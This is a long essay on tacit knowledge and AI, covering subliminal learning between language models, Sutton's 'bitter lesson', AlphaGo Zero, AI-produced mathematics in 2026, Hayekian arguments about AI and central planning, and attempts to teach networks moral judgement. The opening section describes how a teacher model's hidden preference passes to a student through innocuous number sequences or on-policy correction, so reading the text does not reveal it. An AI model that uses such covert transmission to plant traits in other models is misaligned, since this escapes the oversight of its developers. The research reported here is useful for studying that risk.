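In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect in language models that they called subliminal learning. It resembles what happens to Polanyi's apprentice, who absorbs rules that the master cannot state.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeats the basic experiment. The researchers told a model that it loved cats and asked it to produce sequences of numbers. They removed any visible reference to cats, then trained a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of these examples. The copy tended to choose cats when they asked about its favourite animal and similar matters. According to the paper, the instruction acts much like a fixed pattern added to the first model's internal activity, and the copy learns a similar pattern.

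The effect is much stronger when teacher and student start from the same model, but it can occur when they don't. Tang and colleagues trained many small models on such numbers and counted the runs in which a student favoured the teacher's animal more than any comparison student did. This happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student had started as the same model, with a typical increase of 35 percentage points in those runs. When the two had different starting weights and had been trained on their data in a different order, it happened in 19% of runs, with a typical increase of 0.8 points.

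*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that subliminal learning comes from the common shortcut of training a small add-on instead of all of a model's weights. Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they trained all the weights of one model, so the shortcut cannot be the whole explanation. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that if a teacher loves owls, a student that keeps naming owls may have acquired the preference or only the idea of owls.

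The numbers carry a trace of the teacher's preference, though no reader would notice it. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random ones that preserved only how often the teacher had used each number. Students in one family of models still acquired 40–92% of the preference, and those in another acquired 5–36%. As with the order of adjectives in English, the data contained a regularity that nobody had intended to express.

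The likeness to apprenticeship is limited. The hidden rules Polanyi had in mind belong to the craft, and an apprentice who absorbs them does better work. Loving cats is unrelated to writing numbers and does not make a model better at it. A human apprentice can also learn from a master with a quite different upbringing, whereas this effect depends heavily on teacher and student having nearly the same weights.

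A model can acquire such traits from correction as well as from examples. Tang and colleagues used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes all the text itself, and the student still acquired the teacher's favourite animal, with less training than students that had learned from numbers. A developer who uses one model to correct another therefore cannot find out everything the correction teaches by reading the text.

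## Does the success of general learning methods favour the critics or a new Rationalism?

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues that for seventy years AI researchers kept making the mistake of building their own knowledge of a task into their programs. This helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and the breakthrough came from general methods that improve with more computing power. These methods overtook the hand-built programs because computing power kept getting cheaper. The two he names are search, in which a program works through many possibilities, and learning.

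Most chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game. The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied instead on massive search, and some of these researchers complained that people did not play this way. A similar change came to Go about twenty years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search by using human knowledge of Go, and Sutton says that this work proved "irrelevant, or worse" once others applied search and learning on a large scale. In speech recognition, the change began in the 1970s at a competition sponsored by the American defence research agency DARPA. Entries that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract lost to statistical ones that did far more computation, and today's networks rely on such knowledge even less.

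Some of the successful systems also relied on human knowledge. Kasparov's opponent, Deep Blue, searched about 200 million positions a second, but it scored them using features that its engineers had chosen with a grandmaster's help. Sutton also acknowledges that image-recognition networks keep a few built-in ideas. But the trend he describes is real, and both sides of the argument over Rationalism can cite it in their favour.

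### A victory for whom?

The critics can say that hand-written knowledge did worse than general learning methods because experts could state only part of what they knew, and that programs improved when engineers stopped depending on those statements. Sutton sounds like a critic himself when he calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and tells researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about them.

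His remedy is harder for the critics to accept. He wants researchers to build in "only the meta-methods" that can discover this complexity. A learning algorithm comes close to the all-purpose method of discovery that Bacon wanted. Textbooks explain it in full, and engineers use much the same procedure to train chess programs and shirt-folding robots. On this view, Rationalism survives in a more general form. The technique describes how to learn a craft instead of the craft itself, but it still makes the master unnecessary.

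Oakeshott could answer that people still have to know how to apply the technique, and Sutton offers some evidence for this. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, from September 2025, Sutton says that the standard way of adjusting a network's weights makes it solve the problems it has seen, but does nothing to make it handle new ones well. When a network does generalise, he thinks, it is because researchers fiddled with the design until it did. The general method would then depend on the researchers' practical knowledge. Sutton may be overstating this, since the network that learned modular addition moved from memorised answers to a general rule without anyone stepping in.

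### A Go player without teachers

The best evidence for the Rationalist reading is AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017. An earlier version, AlphaGo, learned first from expert human games and then from playing against itself, and it beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Zero started with the rules of Go and no human games. It learned by repeating four steps.

1. A network looks at a position, gives each possible move a probability, and estimates the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.
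2. A search program uses these guesses to look several moves ahead, and spends most of its effort on the moves that seem to work.
3. The program plays both sides of a game, choosing the moves that the search favours.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the search's choices, and its estimate closer to the actual result.

Leaving out a small term that discourages large weights, the error that training reduces is:

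error = (result − estimate)² − Σ s × ln(p)

For each move, s is the share of the search's effort that went to it, p is the probability the network gave it, and Σ means adding up over all the moves. Suppose the network gave move A 30% and move B 70%, but the search found A more promising and spent 70% of its effort on A and 30% on B. The second part of the error is then 0.95. It falls to 0.61, its lowest possible value, if the network adopts the search's proportions. If s recorded a human master's move, this part of the formula would describe imitation learning, but AlphaGo Zero learns from its own search instead.

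DeepMind then generalised the method in AlphaZero, which also taught itself chess and the Japanese game shogi. The table gives the results of their main matches.

| Match | What the opponent owed to people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero against the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | Training on expert games | Won 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero against AlphaGo Master | Training on expert games, and some hand-chosen features | Won 89–11 |
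| AlphaZero against Stockfish, at chess | Hand-written rules for scoring positions | Won 155, lost 6, drew 839 |
| AlphaZero against AlphaGo Zero, at Go | Only the rules of the game | Won 61% |

According to Google DeepMind (2017), AlphaGo Zero developed unconventional strategies of its own and, after 40 days of practice, overtook Master, which had defeated the world number one, Ke Jie.

DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on expert games. It was better than AlphaGo Zero's network at predicting what human experts would play, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. Learning to play as people do was therefore different from learning to play well.

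AlphaGo Zero resembles the mind without tradition that Oakeshott's Rationalist wanted. It had no master to trust and no customs to absorb, and nothing in Polanyi's account of apprenticeship suggests that such a learner could succeed. But the knowledge it acquired was not technical. Nobody wrote down what it learned, and grandmasters had to study AlphaZero's chess concepts through solved puzzles. The critics had joined two claims: that rules cannot capture a skill, and that people can get the skill only from those who have it. AlphaGo Zero's success is compatible with the first claim but refutes the second in Go.

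Go is unusually well suited to a program like AlphaGo Zero because its rules are exact, every game has a definite winner, and the program can play millions of games at no risk. Engineers could write out the whole world in which it practised, as they could not with a cook's kitchen, so that world was itself a piece of technical knowledge.

### Experience instead of examples

Sutton told Patel he was not sure whether language models confirm the bitter lesson. They use a general method and enormous computing power, but he said they are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them, as had happened to chess and Go programs that depended on human knowledge. A language model learns what a person did in a situation. In his view, it has no goal that would make a response right or wrong, so it cannot learn by acting whether a response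 was wrong.

Patel objected that imitation gives a model a sensible starting point. If it already gets some answers right, developers can reward those and then let it learn from experience. Sutton agreed that nothing rules this out in principle, but said that in practice researchers who began with human knowledge had become locked into it.

Patel and Sutton also disagreed about how people learn. Patel described the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of seal hunting in the Arctic, which involves too many steps for anyone to work out alone, so the young have to copy their elders. Sutton accepted the example but called such learning "a small thing" on top of the trial and error that people share with other animals. "Squirrels don't go to school," he said. Oakeshott would have replied that he was writing about human activities like cooking, science and politics.

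Yet Sutton agrees with the critics about what makes someone good at a job. He thinks the world is too big for anyone to teach a learner everything beforehand. A new employee becomes useful by meeting particular colleagues and clients and learning what they like, and he thinks an AI system would have to do the same. He denies as firmly as Oakeshott did that a rulebook is enough, but he thinks the learner needs contact with the world more than contact with a master.

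David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Sutton turn this into a programme for AI in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that human data is running out as a source of improvement, and that AI systems should learn over long periods from the consequences of their actions. In training by human feedback, a rater judges an answer before anyone has acted on it, so the model cannot discover a good strategy that raters fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded rewards", which are based on what happens after an action is taken. For example, an expert who approves a cake recipe is only predicting how the cake will turn out, whereas someone who eats the cake can report whether it was good.

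People are still part of the process. The eater judges the result, and Silver and Sutton suggest that users should state the goals and correct the reward when it goes wrong. But the process no longer needs a master, because the eater doesn't have to know how to bake.

Both men have since started companies to pursue the idea. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, puts the value of Silver's company at $5 billion. Sutton co-founded Oak Lab, and Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports his estimate that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. So far, though, the evidence fits Patel's view better. The leading models of 2026 are still trained first on human text and then through practice, and the robots that fold shirts were first trained on recorded human demonstrations. Sutton can fairly say that practice plays a growing part. He also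 told Patel that the bitter lesson was an observation about seventy years of research and might not hold for the next seventy.

### Ignoring the manual

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati thinks that the preference for learning has gone too far. In *Polanyi's Revenge*, a 2021 column in Communications of the ACM, he accepts that programs had to learn to recognise faces from examples, because nobody could explain how people do it. But researchers then began using examples for tasks where people do have explicit knowledge. One group trained a network on billions of examples to solve Rubik's Cube, whose rules are simple. He had also heard of companies that turned their written procedures into training data so that a network could learn the procedures from it. He compares this to a new employee who refuses to read the procedures and insists on learning them by watching.

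His objection is partly about waste, but mostly about safety. A system that has learned its own representations may share no vocabulary with the people who depend on it, so they can neither advise it nor challenge its decisions. He cites a commercially approved melanoma-detection program that could be misled by surgical ink next to harmless moles. If the program had been able to take advice, a dermatologist could have told it in one sentence to ignore the ink.

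Current language models can accept explicit knowledge. A company can put its procedures in the prompt, and a model asked to solve a Rubik's Cube can write and run a program that uses a known method. Kambhampati's complaint about systems that accept no explicit knowledge therefore no longer applies to these models, but it does apply to a network that maps images directly to diagnoses.

His worry about safety still holds in a narrower form. A model learned from examples how to follow instructions, and it may misapply a procedure it has just read, as Ryle's stupid chess player misapplied his maxims. Explicit knowledge gives firmer protection when a separate program enforces it. For example, people write mathematical proofs in the language Lean so that a computer can check every step. Lean rejects any proof with a wrong step, so people can trust the result without understanding the model that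 produced it. But this works only where someone can say exactly what counts as correct, and no one has managed that for a diagnosis or a letter of condolence.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics has such a standard, and AI has advanced most dramatically there. djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) reports that AI alone, or people relying heavily on it, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. According to a count from the same analysis, quoted in Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026), 95 of the 300 most-discussed problems were solved in 2026, only seven of them by people working without AI. The best-known case is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 with consequences for how the prime numbers are spaced. By djbinder's account, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic settled it on 20 November, working with the company's internal Claude models.

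In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that its model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and that each result took about three hours of computing on average. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so most were general proofs. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), almost all came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt.

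This is hard to call technical knowledge. Mathematicians can learn the rules of proof from textbooks, but not which of the countless permitted steps is worth taking. They develop that sense through years of work, usually under a supervisor.

AlphaProof, an earlier system from DeepMind, shows how a machine can acquire some of it by practice. According to The Decoder, it combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning method. Silver and Sutton say that it started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by trying out steps in a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

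On the Cosmos Institute's website, a reader of Georgescu and Narayanamurti's essay on scientific breakthroughs suggested that mathematics and programming give AI something like a world to act in. A machine can try a step there, fail and try again, so nobody has to write the tacit knowledge down first. Another reader objected that exploring is different from possessing tacit knowledge. That is true, but exploring can produce tacit knowledge, as it did when Nyíri learned to cycle.

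### What came from the mathematicians

None of these systems is a mathematical AlphaGo Zero, because human writing gave them a great deal before they practised.

AI models' mathematical results have drawn partly on existing human methods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of replacing one kind of geometrical object with another. He found that OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart" used the trick and two papers built on it. Leech and colleagues note that in another OpenAI result, on the zeta function (the subject of the Riemann hypothesis), the paper's stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible. Sometimes the model contributed even less. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that Google's Gemini "solved" one of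 Erdős's problems by finding an offhand remark in a 1981 paper.

Sauer's case also shows the limits of this explanation. His papers contained the trick, but not the observation that it would work on those two problems. The model had to supply that observation, which took the kind of judgement that, according to the regress of rules argument, no list of tricks can provide. It is unclear whether the model learned to do this by reading mathematics or by practising it. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs.

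People also supplied the questions. The rules of Go define winning. Mathematics has no equivalent, so a program could prove true but pointless statements forever. The Riemann hypothesis matters because generations of mathematicians found that other results depended on it, and a machine given only axioms and a proof checker would have no reason to single it out. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to judge whether that statement expresses what mathematicians meant. This was easy for the zeta result, whose formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition.

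Some mathematicians think that the machines have missed the point of mathematics. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, says that the real product of mathematical work is human understanding, and calls theorems and proofs its "residue". Bessis (2026) opens *The fall of the theorem economy* with a similar remark by the mathematician Bill Thurston, and says that one of his own best theorems was easy to prove once he had the preliminaries right. If the hard part is often finding the right definitions, a machine gets little practice at it from a proof checker, which accepts clumsy definitions as readily as good ones. But this is too dismissive as a general verdict on the machines. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in OpenAI's papers could do many new things with them, so the proofs evidently contain something to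 understand.

### Different stages, different readings

The critics' reading fits pretraining and training on demonstrations. In both, the procedure is general, but what the network learns depends on whatever examples skilled people have left, and no summary of their rules has worked as well. The reading fits human feedback less closely, because raters convey a standard without showing how to meet it.

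Reinforcement learning against an exact check is closer to what the Rationalist hoped for. Engineers write down a procedure and a test of success, and the machine acquires a skill that no master taught it. But it still has to practise, which Bacon's method was supposed to make unnecessary, and its skill, like a cook's, is not written down. This kind of training has done without human examples entirely only in closed worlds such as Go and chess. In mathematics it started from what mathematicians had written, and nobody has yet written a test of success for cooking or politics.

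## Does the success of these networks vindicate the critique of Rationalism?

The critique of Rationalism is a theory of skill used to support political conclusions. It combines four claims, and one can accept some without the others.

1. Skilled people know more than they can state.
2. They acquire that knowledge only by taking part in a practice.
3. Nobody can therefore collect it in one place.
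4. Reform that outsiders design, without that knowledge, therefore tends to fail.

Ryle and Polanyi were mostly concerned with how people hold and acquire skill. Hayek argued against central economic planning on the grounds that nobody could collect such knowledge. Oakeshott, and later the American political scientist James C. Scott, applied the critique to reform.

### Do people know more than they can state?

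The philosopher Charles Lowney (2026), in *Polanyi's Relevance for the Future of Philosophy*, calls the recent advance of AI a "strong validation" of Polanyi. In Polanyi's account, people combine clues into a whole, as a reader combines letters into words and words into a sentence. A neural network also combines many inputs at once and passes the results to further layers, which combine them again. Training resembles practice too, because repetition makes the desired response more likely.

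These networks resemble human thinking only loosely. Many systems combine parts in stages, so the success of one does not show that people work the same way. Nanda and colleagues also untangled the hidden layers of the network that learned modular addition and made them fully explicit, which Lowney holds nobody can do for any network.

The history of AI supports Polanyi better, since programs that learned from examples went much further than those built from specialists' stated rules. (As Kambhampati complained, researchers have also used examples where people could state the rules perfectly well, so success at learning isn't always a sign of tacit knowledge.)

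The same success counts against another of Polanyi's views. According to Lowney, Polanyi believed that tacit knowledge separates people from machines, which he thought ran on explicit principles. Lowney now says the difference is that people and other animals live in their bodies and experience meaning, while a machine only manipulates signs. That may be true, but it does not imply that the machine will do any particular job worse.

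Nyíri had met a similar difficulty in 1988, when computer programs were already making some medical diagnoses. He found it "quite disturbing" that a machine could apply general rules to particular cases, since it lacked the social background that judgement seemed to require. The regress of rules, he wrote, "somehow loses its magic" once one considers expert systems, which carry out their rules automatically. Neural networks do not restore the argument's force, because they also run automatically. The regress still shows that explicit rules cannot be the whole of intelligent action, but it does not show that the rest has to be human. The difficulty of interviewing experts is now better evidence than the regress that people know more than they can state.

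### Does a learner have to take part?

Networks count most directly against the claim that a learner must take part in a practice. AlphaGo Zero became stronger at Go than any human without contact with human players. Language models have learned a good deal about programming and legal argument from written records, without working alongside a programmer or a lawyer.

The critics could still argue that most networks depend on a community of practitioners, because these networks learn from records that people left while taking part in a practice. When the law changes, or customers start asking about a new product, people have to keep practising to supply new examples, unless the machine can practise for itself.

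Nyíri's strong thesis can survive in this form, since it allowed that knowledge might outlive its tradition in a different kind of setting, and a data centre is one. But traditionalists wanted the thesis to show that anyone who needs the knowledge must join the tradition, and it no longer shows this, because a company can buy the records instead.

### From unstated skill to central control

The economist David Autor based a forecast about jobs on Polanyi's idea. *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014) argued that the hardest tasks to automate are those that people understand only tacitly, because programmers cannot write rules that nobody can state. In a 2024 essay for Noema, Autor took almost the opposite view of AI, writing that it acquires tacit knowledge well because it learns from examples, but is less trustworthy with facts and rules. His 2014 forecast was right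 about people, but it assumed that someone must state a skill before a machine can acquire it.

Hayek's argument against planning has a similar gap. A planner would need people's practical skill and their knowledge of passing facts, such as which lorry is about to make a half-empty journey. Hayek argued that people cannot put most of this into the reports and statistics a planner relies on, so they must make the decisions themselves. But a network can learn from records of what people do, as the customer-support assistant did, without anyone having to explain it. The more unstated skill a network learns this way, the stronger the evidence that people had such skill and that it doesn't have to stay with them. Polanyi's theory of knowledge can therefore be right even if Hayek's conclusion from it is wrong.

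*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) turns this into an economic model. One of its examples is a chain of cafés with a headquarters and two local managers.

1. The three parties decide who will own the cafés.
2. Each puts effort into the business. A manager might learn what people in the neighbourhood like to eat, for example. No contract can specify this effort in advance.
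3. They divide the proceeds according to what each party adds, averaged over the different orders in which they could have joined.

A manager who owns her café has more reason to learn about the neighbourhood, because she could still run the café if she fell out with headquarters. If headquarters owns it, she would have no café to run after a falling-out.

If the manager's knowledge cannot be transferred and the café is worthless without it, headquarters gains nothing by owning the café, and its ownership removes her reason to make the extra effort. The business as a whole does better if she owns the café. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig present this as a formal version of Hayek's argument.

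AI changes the result through two channels. One is that it makes local knowledge transferable, so headquarters can own both the café and the knowledge needed to run it. Whether it should depends on two numbers. The first, λ, is how many times more a manager's extra effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés together. The second, α, is the share of that effort's ordinary value that she could obtain without headquarters. Leaving out a part that is the same either way, her reward for extra effort is proportional to λ/6 if headquarters owns the cafés, and to 1/6 + α/2 if she owns hers. Multiplying both by six gives the condition under which central ownership is better:

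λ > 1 + 3α

If a manager could get 20% of the value alone, central ownership is better once coordination makes her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. If she could get 50%, the threshold is 2.5 times. Central ownership may be better below these thresholds too, because it also gives headquarters more reason to make an effort.

The other channel is attention. Headquarters may hold all the knowledge and still be unable to process it. If there are N similar cafés and headquarters can handle only K of them, the condition becomes:

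λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) ÷ (N − 1))

With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, a headquarters that can handle ten of them needs a λ above 12, which is hardly realistic. If it can handle all 100, it needs a λ of only about 1.2.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig conclude that powerful AI will favour larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They warn that political power may become more concentrated too, and that people may have less reason to acquire skills. They expect some decisions to stay local because the cases are rare, a distant computer would react too slowly, or the law requires a human. But they think such decisions will make up a shrinking share of the economy.

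The model assumes that AI can make local knowledge transferable and derives the consequences, so it can't be evidence that AI will do so. The accompanying historical evidence doesn't settle this either. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan," its co-founder said. But this was an expert system, so the case shows how much of a biscuit shop can be run by written rules. The share of American retail sales going to the four largest firms has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%, but much of that rise also came before modern AI.

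### What Hayek's defenders reply

One reply is that much economic knowledge does not exist until someone acts. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, draws on the economists Lynne Kiesling and Peter Boettke to distinguish information, which is what people already know, from knowledge, which arises as they act and interpret the results. For example, a café manager finds out whether customers will pay for a new pastry by putting it on the counter, and nobody could have collected that fact beforehand. Acemoglu (2023) likewise reads Hayek as concerned with the creation of information as much as its use, and doubts that even an all-powerful language model could handle knowledge that "by its nature cannot enter into statistics".

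This is a good objection to a model that has only read old records, but it is weaker against a system that can act. Headquarters could put the pastry in 20 cafés on Monday morning and have the sales figures by evening, much as Silver and Sutton want AI systems to learn from the consequences of what they do. Someone has to sell the pastry locally, but the decision to try it can come from anywhere. The chain may lose variety, though, since 100 managers acting independently will try things that no single designer would have thought of.

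Davidson has a better argument against planning a whole economy. A firm can plan because it buys and sells in outside markets, where it can see from prices what flour, ovens and labour are worth to others. A planner who replaced all the markets would have no such prices to work from. The café model is therefore a stronger argument for big companies than for central planning. Boettke and Giguère, in *Markets and Machines*, also deny that AI can replace the process by which markets discover what people want.

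Another reply is that local knowledge changes too fast to collect. *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, a statement of aims published by the AI company Thinking Machines in July 2026, describes productive knowledge as "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately", and gives the example of a shopkeeper who keeps rearranging goods and prices. Most AI companies train a model in one place and then freeze it, so it learns little from the people who use it. The statement makes an exception for chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and no relevant knowledge is hidden.

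Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in this argument. Its revenue comes from Tinker, a tool customers use to adapt AI models to their own work (Ghaffary, 2026, *Murati's Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*). The company says openly in its statement that it benefits when customers use what is distinctive about them. That does not make the argument wrong, but the product conflicts with part of it, because customers who train a model on their own firm's know-how put that know-how into a file that can be copied. The company's real disagreement with Brynjolfsson and Hitzig is over who should own the file. How quickly knowledge goes out of date also depends partly on how often a developer can afford to retrain.

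Knowledge that people hold privately is harder to obtain, because they may have good reasons to keep it to themselves. A manager, for example, becomes easier to replace once she has taught the system everything she knows. *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), by the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, gives an example from Chinese government. Senior officials judged provincial administrators by statistics such as economic growth, and the administrators learned to manipulate the figures. If senior officials use a language model to assess them instead, Farrell and Shalizi expect the administrators to start manipulating the documents it reads. A better model might catch more of this manipulation, but it would not remove the motive. Hayek's conclusion may therefore hold up better where people's interests conflict than where people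 cannot explain what they know.

### Metis and the planner's map

Scott's book *Seeing Like a State* (1998) is the best-known modern version of the case against reform from outside. Scott used the Greek word metis for knowledge that people acquire only through long practice at similar but rarely identical tasks, such as a farmer's knowledge of a particular piece of land. He contrasted it with techne, knowledge that people can express as precise rules. The two are close to Oakeshott's practical and technical knowledge. Scott argued that states simplify what they govern to see it from a distance, and then remake it to match the simplification. In eighteenth-century Germany, foresters replaced mixed forests with straight rows of trees, which were easier to map and fell. The new forests made more money at first but were less resistant to some diseases.

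DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, places Scott's book at the end of the long campaign by Hayek and other Austrian economists against central planning. But *Markets and Metis* (2024) points out that Hayek thought prices were indispensable for using dispersed knowledge, while Scott thought capitalist markets also simplified in harmful ways. They drew different politics from much the same theory of knowledge, so the theory alone cannot settle the politics.

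Several writers think that AI repeats the planner's mistake. Farrell and Fourcade (2023) argue that machine-learning systems serve a similar function to the bureaucratic categories Scott described. Horning, in *The slovenly wilderness*, sees AI as an attempt to do without local knowledge and to take power from the people who have it. He does not expect the attempt to succeed completely. Following Scott, he predicts that people will develop new local know-how for dealing with AI systems, including ways to get around them, though he thinks those whom the data misrepresent will suffer first.

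Farrell and Shalizi explain that every model discards detail, and that training for good results on average means accepting worse results in rare situations. People who seldom appear in the training data are therefore more likely to get poor answers, and the model may not indicate that those answers are unreliable. This matters for metis because much of what an experienced farmer or nurse knows concerns unusual cases.

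Still, a language model can pick up regularities that nobody had named, such as the order of adjectives, whereas a census form records only the answers to questions its designer thought of. Farrell recognises this difference in Programmable Mutter's *High Modernism made our world*, an essay he wrote after Scott's death in 2024. He says language models are not techne, though they are not metis either, and he leaves open whether they will make the problems Scott described better or worse. The charge fits a system that sorts welfare claimants into a few risk groups better than it fits a model that can read each claimant's letters.

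### Does reform from outside tend to fail?

The claim about reform was already doubtful before neural networks became important. In a 1999 review of *Seeing Like a State* in the London Review of Books, the economist Paul Seabright calls the book's last chapter a "hymn to metis". His opening example is a couple with no experience of making wine who bought a vineyard in the Languedoc in the early 1970s. They followed the advice of two professors, one an expert on wine and the other on its geology, and critics soon compared their wine with the great Bordeaux. Seabright says most people who hear the story expect it to end badly, because we like stories in which book learning fails.

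One of Seabright's more serious examples is infant mortality, which fell dramatically when modern hygiene and public health replaced folk practices such as, in some places, cutting umbilical cords with dirty sickles. Scientific farming has caused environmental damage, but he thinks classing it with Soviet collectivisation is absurd. He also thinks Scott never makes clear whether a scheme counts as a failure if it disappoints its keenest supporters, or only if people would have been better off without it.

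Oakeshott could answer that the professors had judgement as well as textbooks, and that the couple had to learn by doing. Seabright agrees that metis is valuable and needs defending. But his criticism of the evidence is fair, because a collection of failed schemes leaves out the ones that worked and so cannot show that such schemes tend to fail.

Better information might have helped in Maoist China, where, as Farrell and Shalizi recall, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central government took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. But some of the worst failures had little to do with missing knowledge. Acemoglu argues that Stalin knew enough about Ukraine in the early 1930s, and used what he knew to extract as much grain as possible, in a famine that killed five million people. A planner with a perfect model of every village could do the same.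 Acemoglu therefore still favours decentralisation, but he points out that the companies building AI are themselves centralising information. He thinks governments may have to regulate them to keep information dispersed, although people have usually cited Hayek against regulation.

Oakeshott objected to Rationalists who ignored a community's habits because no book contained them. A reformer with a good network would be an unusual Rationalist, because the network would be trained on those habits. But a reform changes the practice that supplied the examples. Records of how a village farms its scattered plots don't show how the same families would behave after officials moved them to a new settlement. The taxi-route network had a complete record of good journeys, yet its routes still failed after a few detours. The more ambitious the reform, the more reason the reformer would have to distrust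 the model, and it would be better to try the change in one village first.

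## Can a network learn moral judgement from examples of human judgement?

A network might learn moral judgement from examples, as other networks have learned to play chess and fold shirts, if moral judgement in general is a skill that people learn from those around them and can rarely put into rules. Most people learn what to say to a widow at a funeral in this way, just as they learn what food to serve there, and a cook who knows what to serve probably also knows what to say. Researchers have tried to teach a network moral judgement using 1.7 million human judgements of everyday conduct.

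### Ethics as expertise

Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1991) argue in *Towards a phenomenology of ethical expertise* that people mature morally much as they learn to drive. A novice driver follows strict rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed. An advanced beginner also recognises the sound of a straining engine, which takes examples to learn. A competent driver notices more than he can deal with, so he picks a plan, attends to what matters for it, and is relieved or shaken by the result. A proficient driver senses at once that he is taking a bend too fast but still has to decide what to do, whereas an expert lifts his foot off the accelerator without having to decide.

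To show how little experts depend on analysis, the brothers had the international chess master Julio Kaplan play at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard about once a second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master.

In one account of moral learning, a child who has learned never to lie tells a murderer where a friend is hiding. After the friend's death, the child regrets this and adopts a better maxim, such as never lying unless the truth might seriously hurt someone. That maxim will sometimes lead to regret too. With enough experience, the person tells the truth or lies as the situation requires, without consulting a maxim. On this account, a learner has to see the same similarities between cases that moral experts see, and has to feel satisfaction or regret at the right outcomes.

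Skidding off the road shows that a driver has made a mistake, but ethics has no such test. The Dreyfus brothers accept that expert conduct is whatever the people already recognised as ethical experts do and approve, which they call circular but not viciously so. *Dreyfus on expertise* objects that Hubert Dreyfus assumes training rids experts of the prejudices they began with. This objection is serious in ethics because a community of slave owners would also have had respected judges of conduct.

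In *Toward a Cognitive Neurobiology of the Moral Virtues*, the philosopher Paul Churchland (1998) uses artificial neural networks to explain how a brain might hold moral knowledge and skill. His later paper *Rules* illustrates the idea with a network that recognises emotions in faces. Each of its 4,096 input units connects to 80 units in the next layer. Training adjusts the connections until happy faces produce similar patterns of activity in that layer, even when the photographs differ greatly. A further layer then distinguishes between the patterns.

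On Churchland's view, moral knowledge is a trained sense of which cases resemble one another. Someone who has met many instances of cheating and of kindness judges a new case by the familiar type it most resembles. Churchland thinks this also explains how people argue. In disputes about abortion, one side likens the early fetus to a "mindless clutch of cells" and the other to an "innocent and defenseless person". Citing a rule against killing does not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether the rule applies to this case.

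### The need for reasons

The philosopher John McDowell argued against Hubert Dreyfus that rationality and self-awareness are present even in our spontaneous actions. Van Grunsven's *Two Forms of Deliberation* sides with McDowell in their dispute over what Aristotle called phronesis, the ability to respond at once to what a situation morally requires. A person can act without deliberating first and still have acted for a reason, which she can give if asked. Someone who has lied may owe such an explanation, whereas nobody asks a driver to justify lifting a foot from the accelerator.

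That reason need not be a general principle. Someone might explain telling a friend bad news by saying "He would have heard it from a stranger", without committing herself to a rule about bad news. McDowell's position therefore gives Rationalism little support, but it requires more than the right verdict. The Dreyfus brothers similarly concede that people must resort to universal principles if they want to justify an act as right, rather than merely do what the wisest people in their culture would do.

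In *Word and Action* (2000), the philosopher Andy Clark argued that moral thought depends on the interplay between know-how learned from examples and what people say about it. He thought that contrasting skill with rules overlooked how language improves the skill. Advice such as "think how this looks to her" can draw attention to something a person has missed, even though it does not settle what to do, and with practice the person may come to notice it unprompted. Talk also lets people with different experience work on a problem together. If Clark is right, a learner that receives only verdicts gets a poorer moral education than a child, who also hears explanations.

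### The Delphi experiment

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues introduced Delphi, a network that predicts how people would judge everyday conduct. They trained it on examples because written rules had proved brittle and choosing the rules would have required more of their own moral judgement. They took the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that one could find people's underlying values by looking for patterns in their judgements of particular cases.

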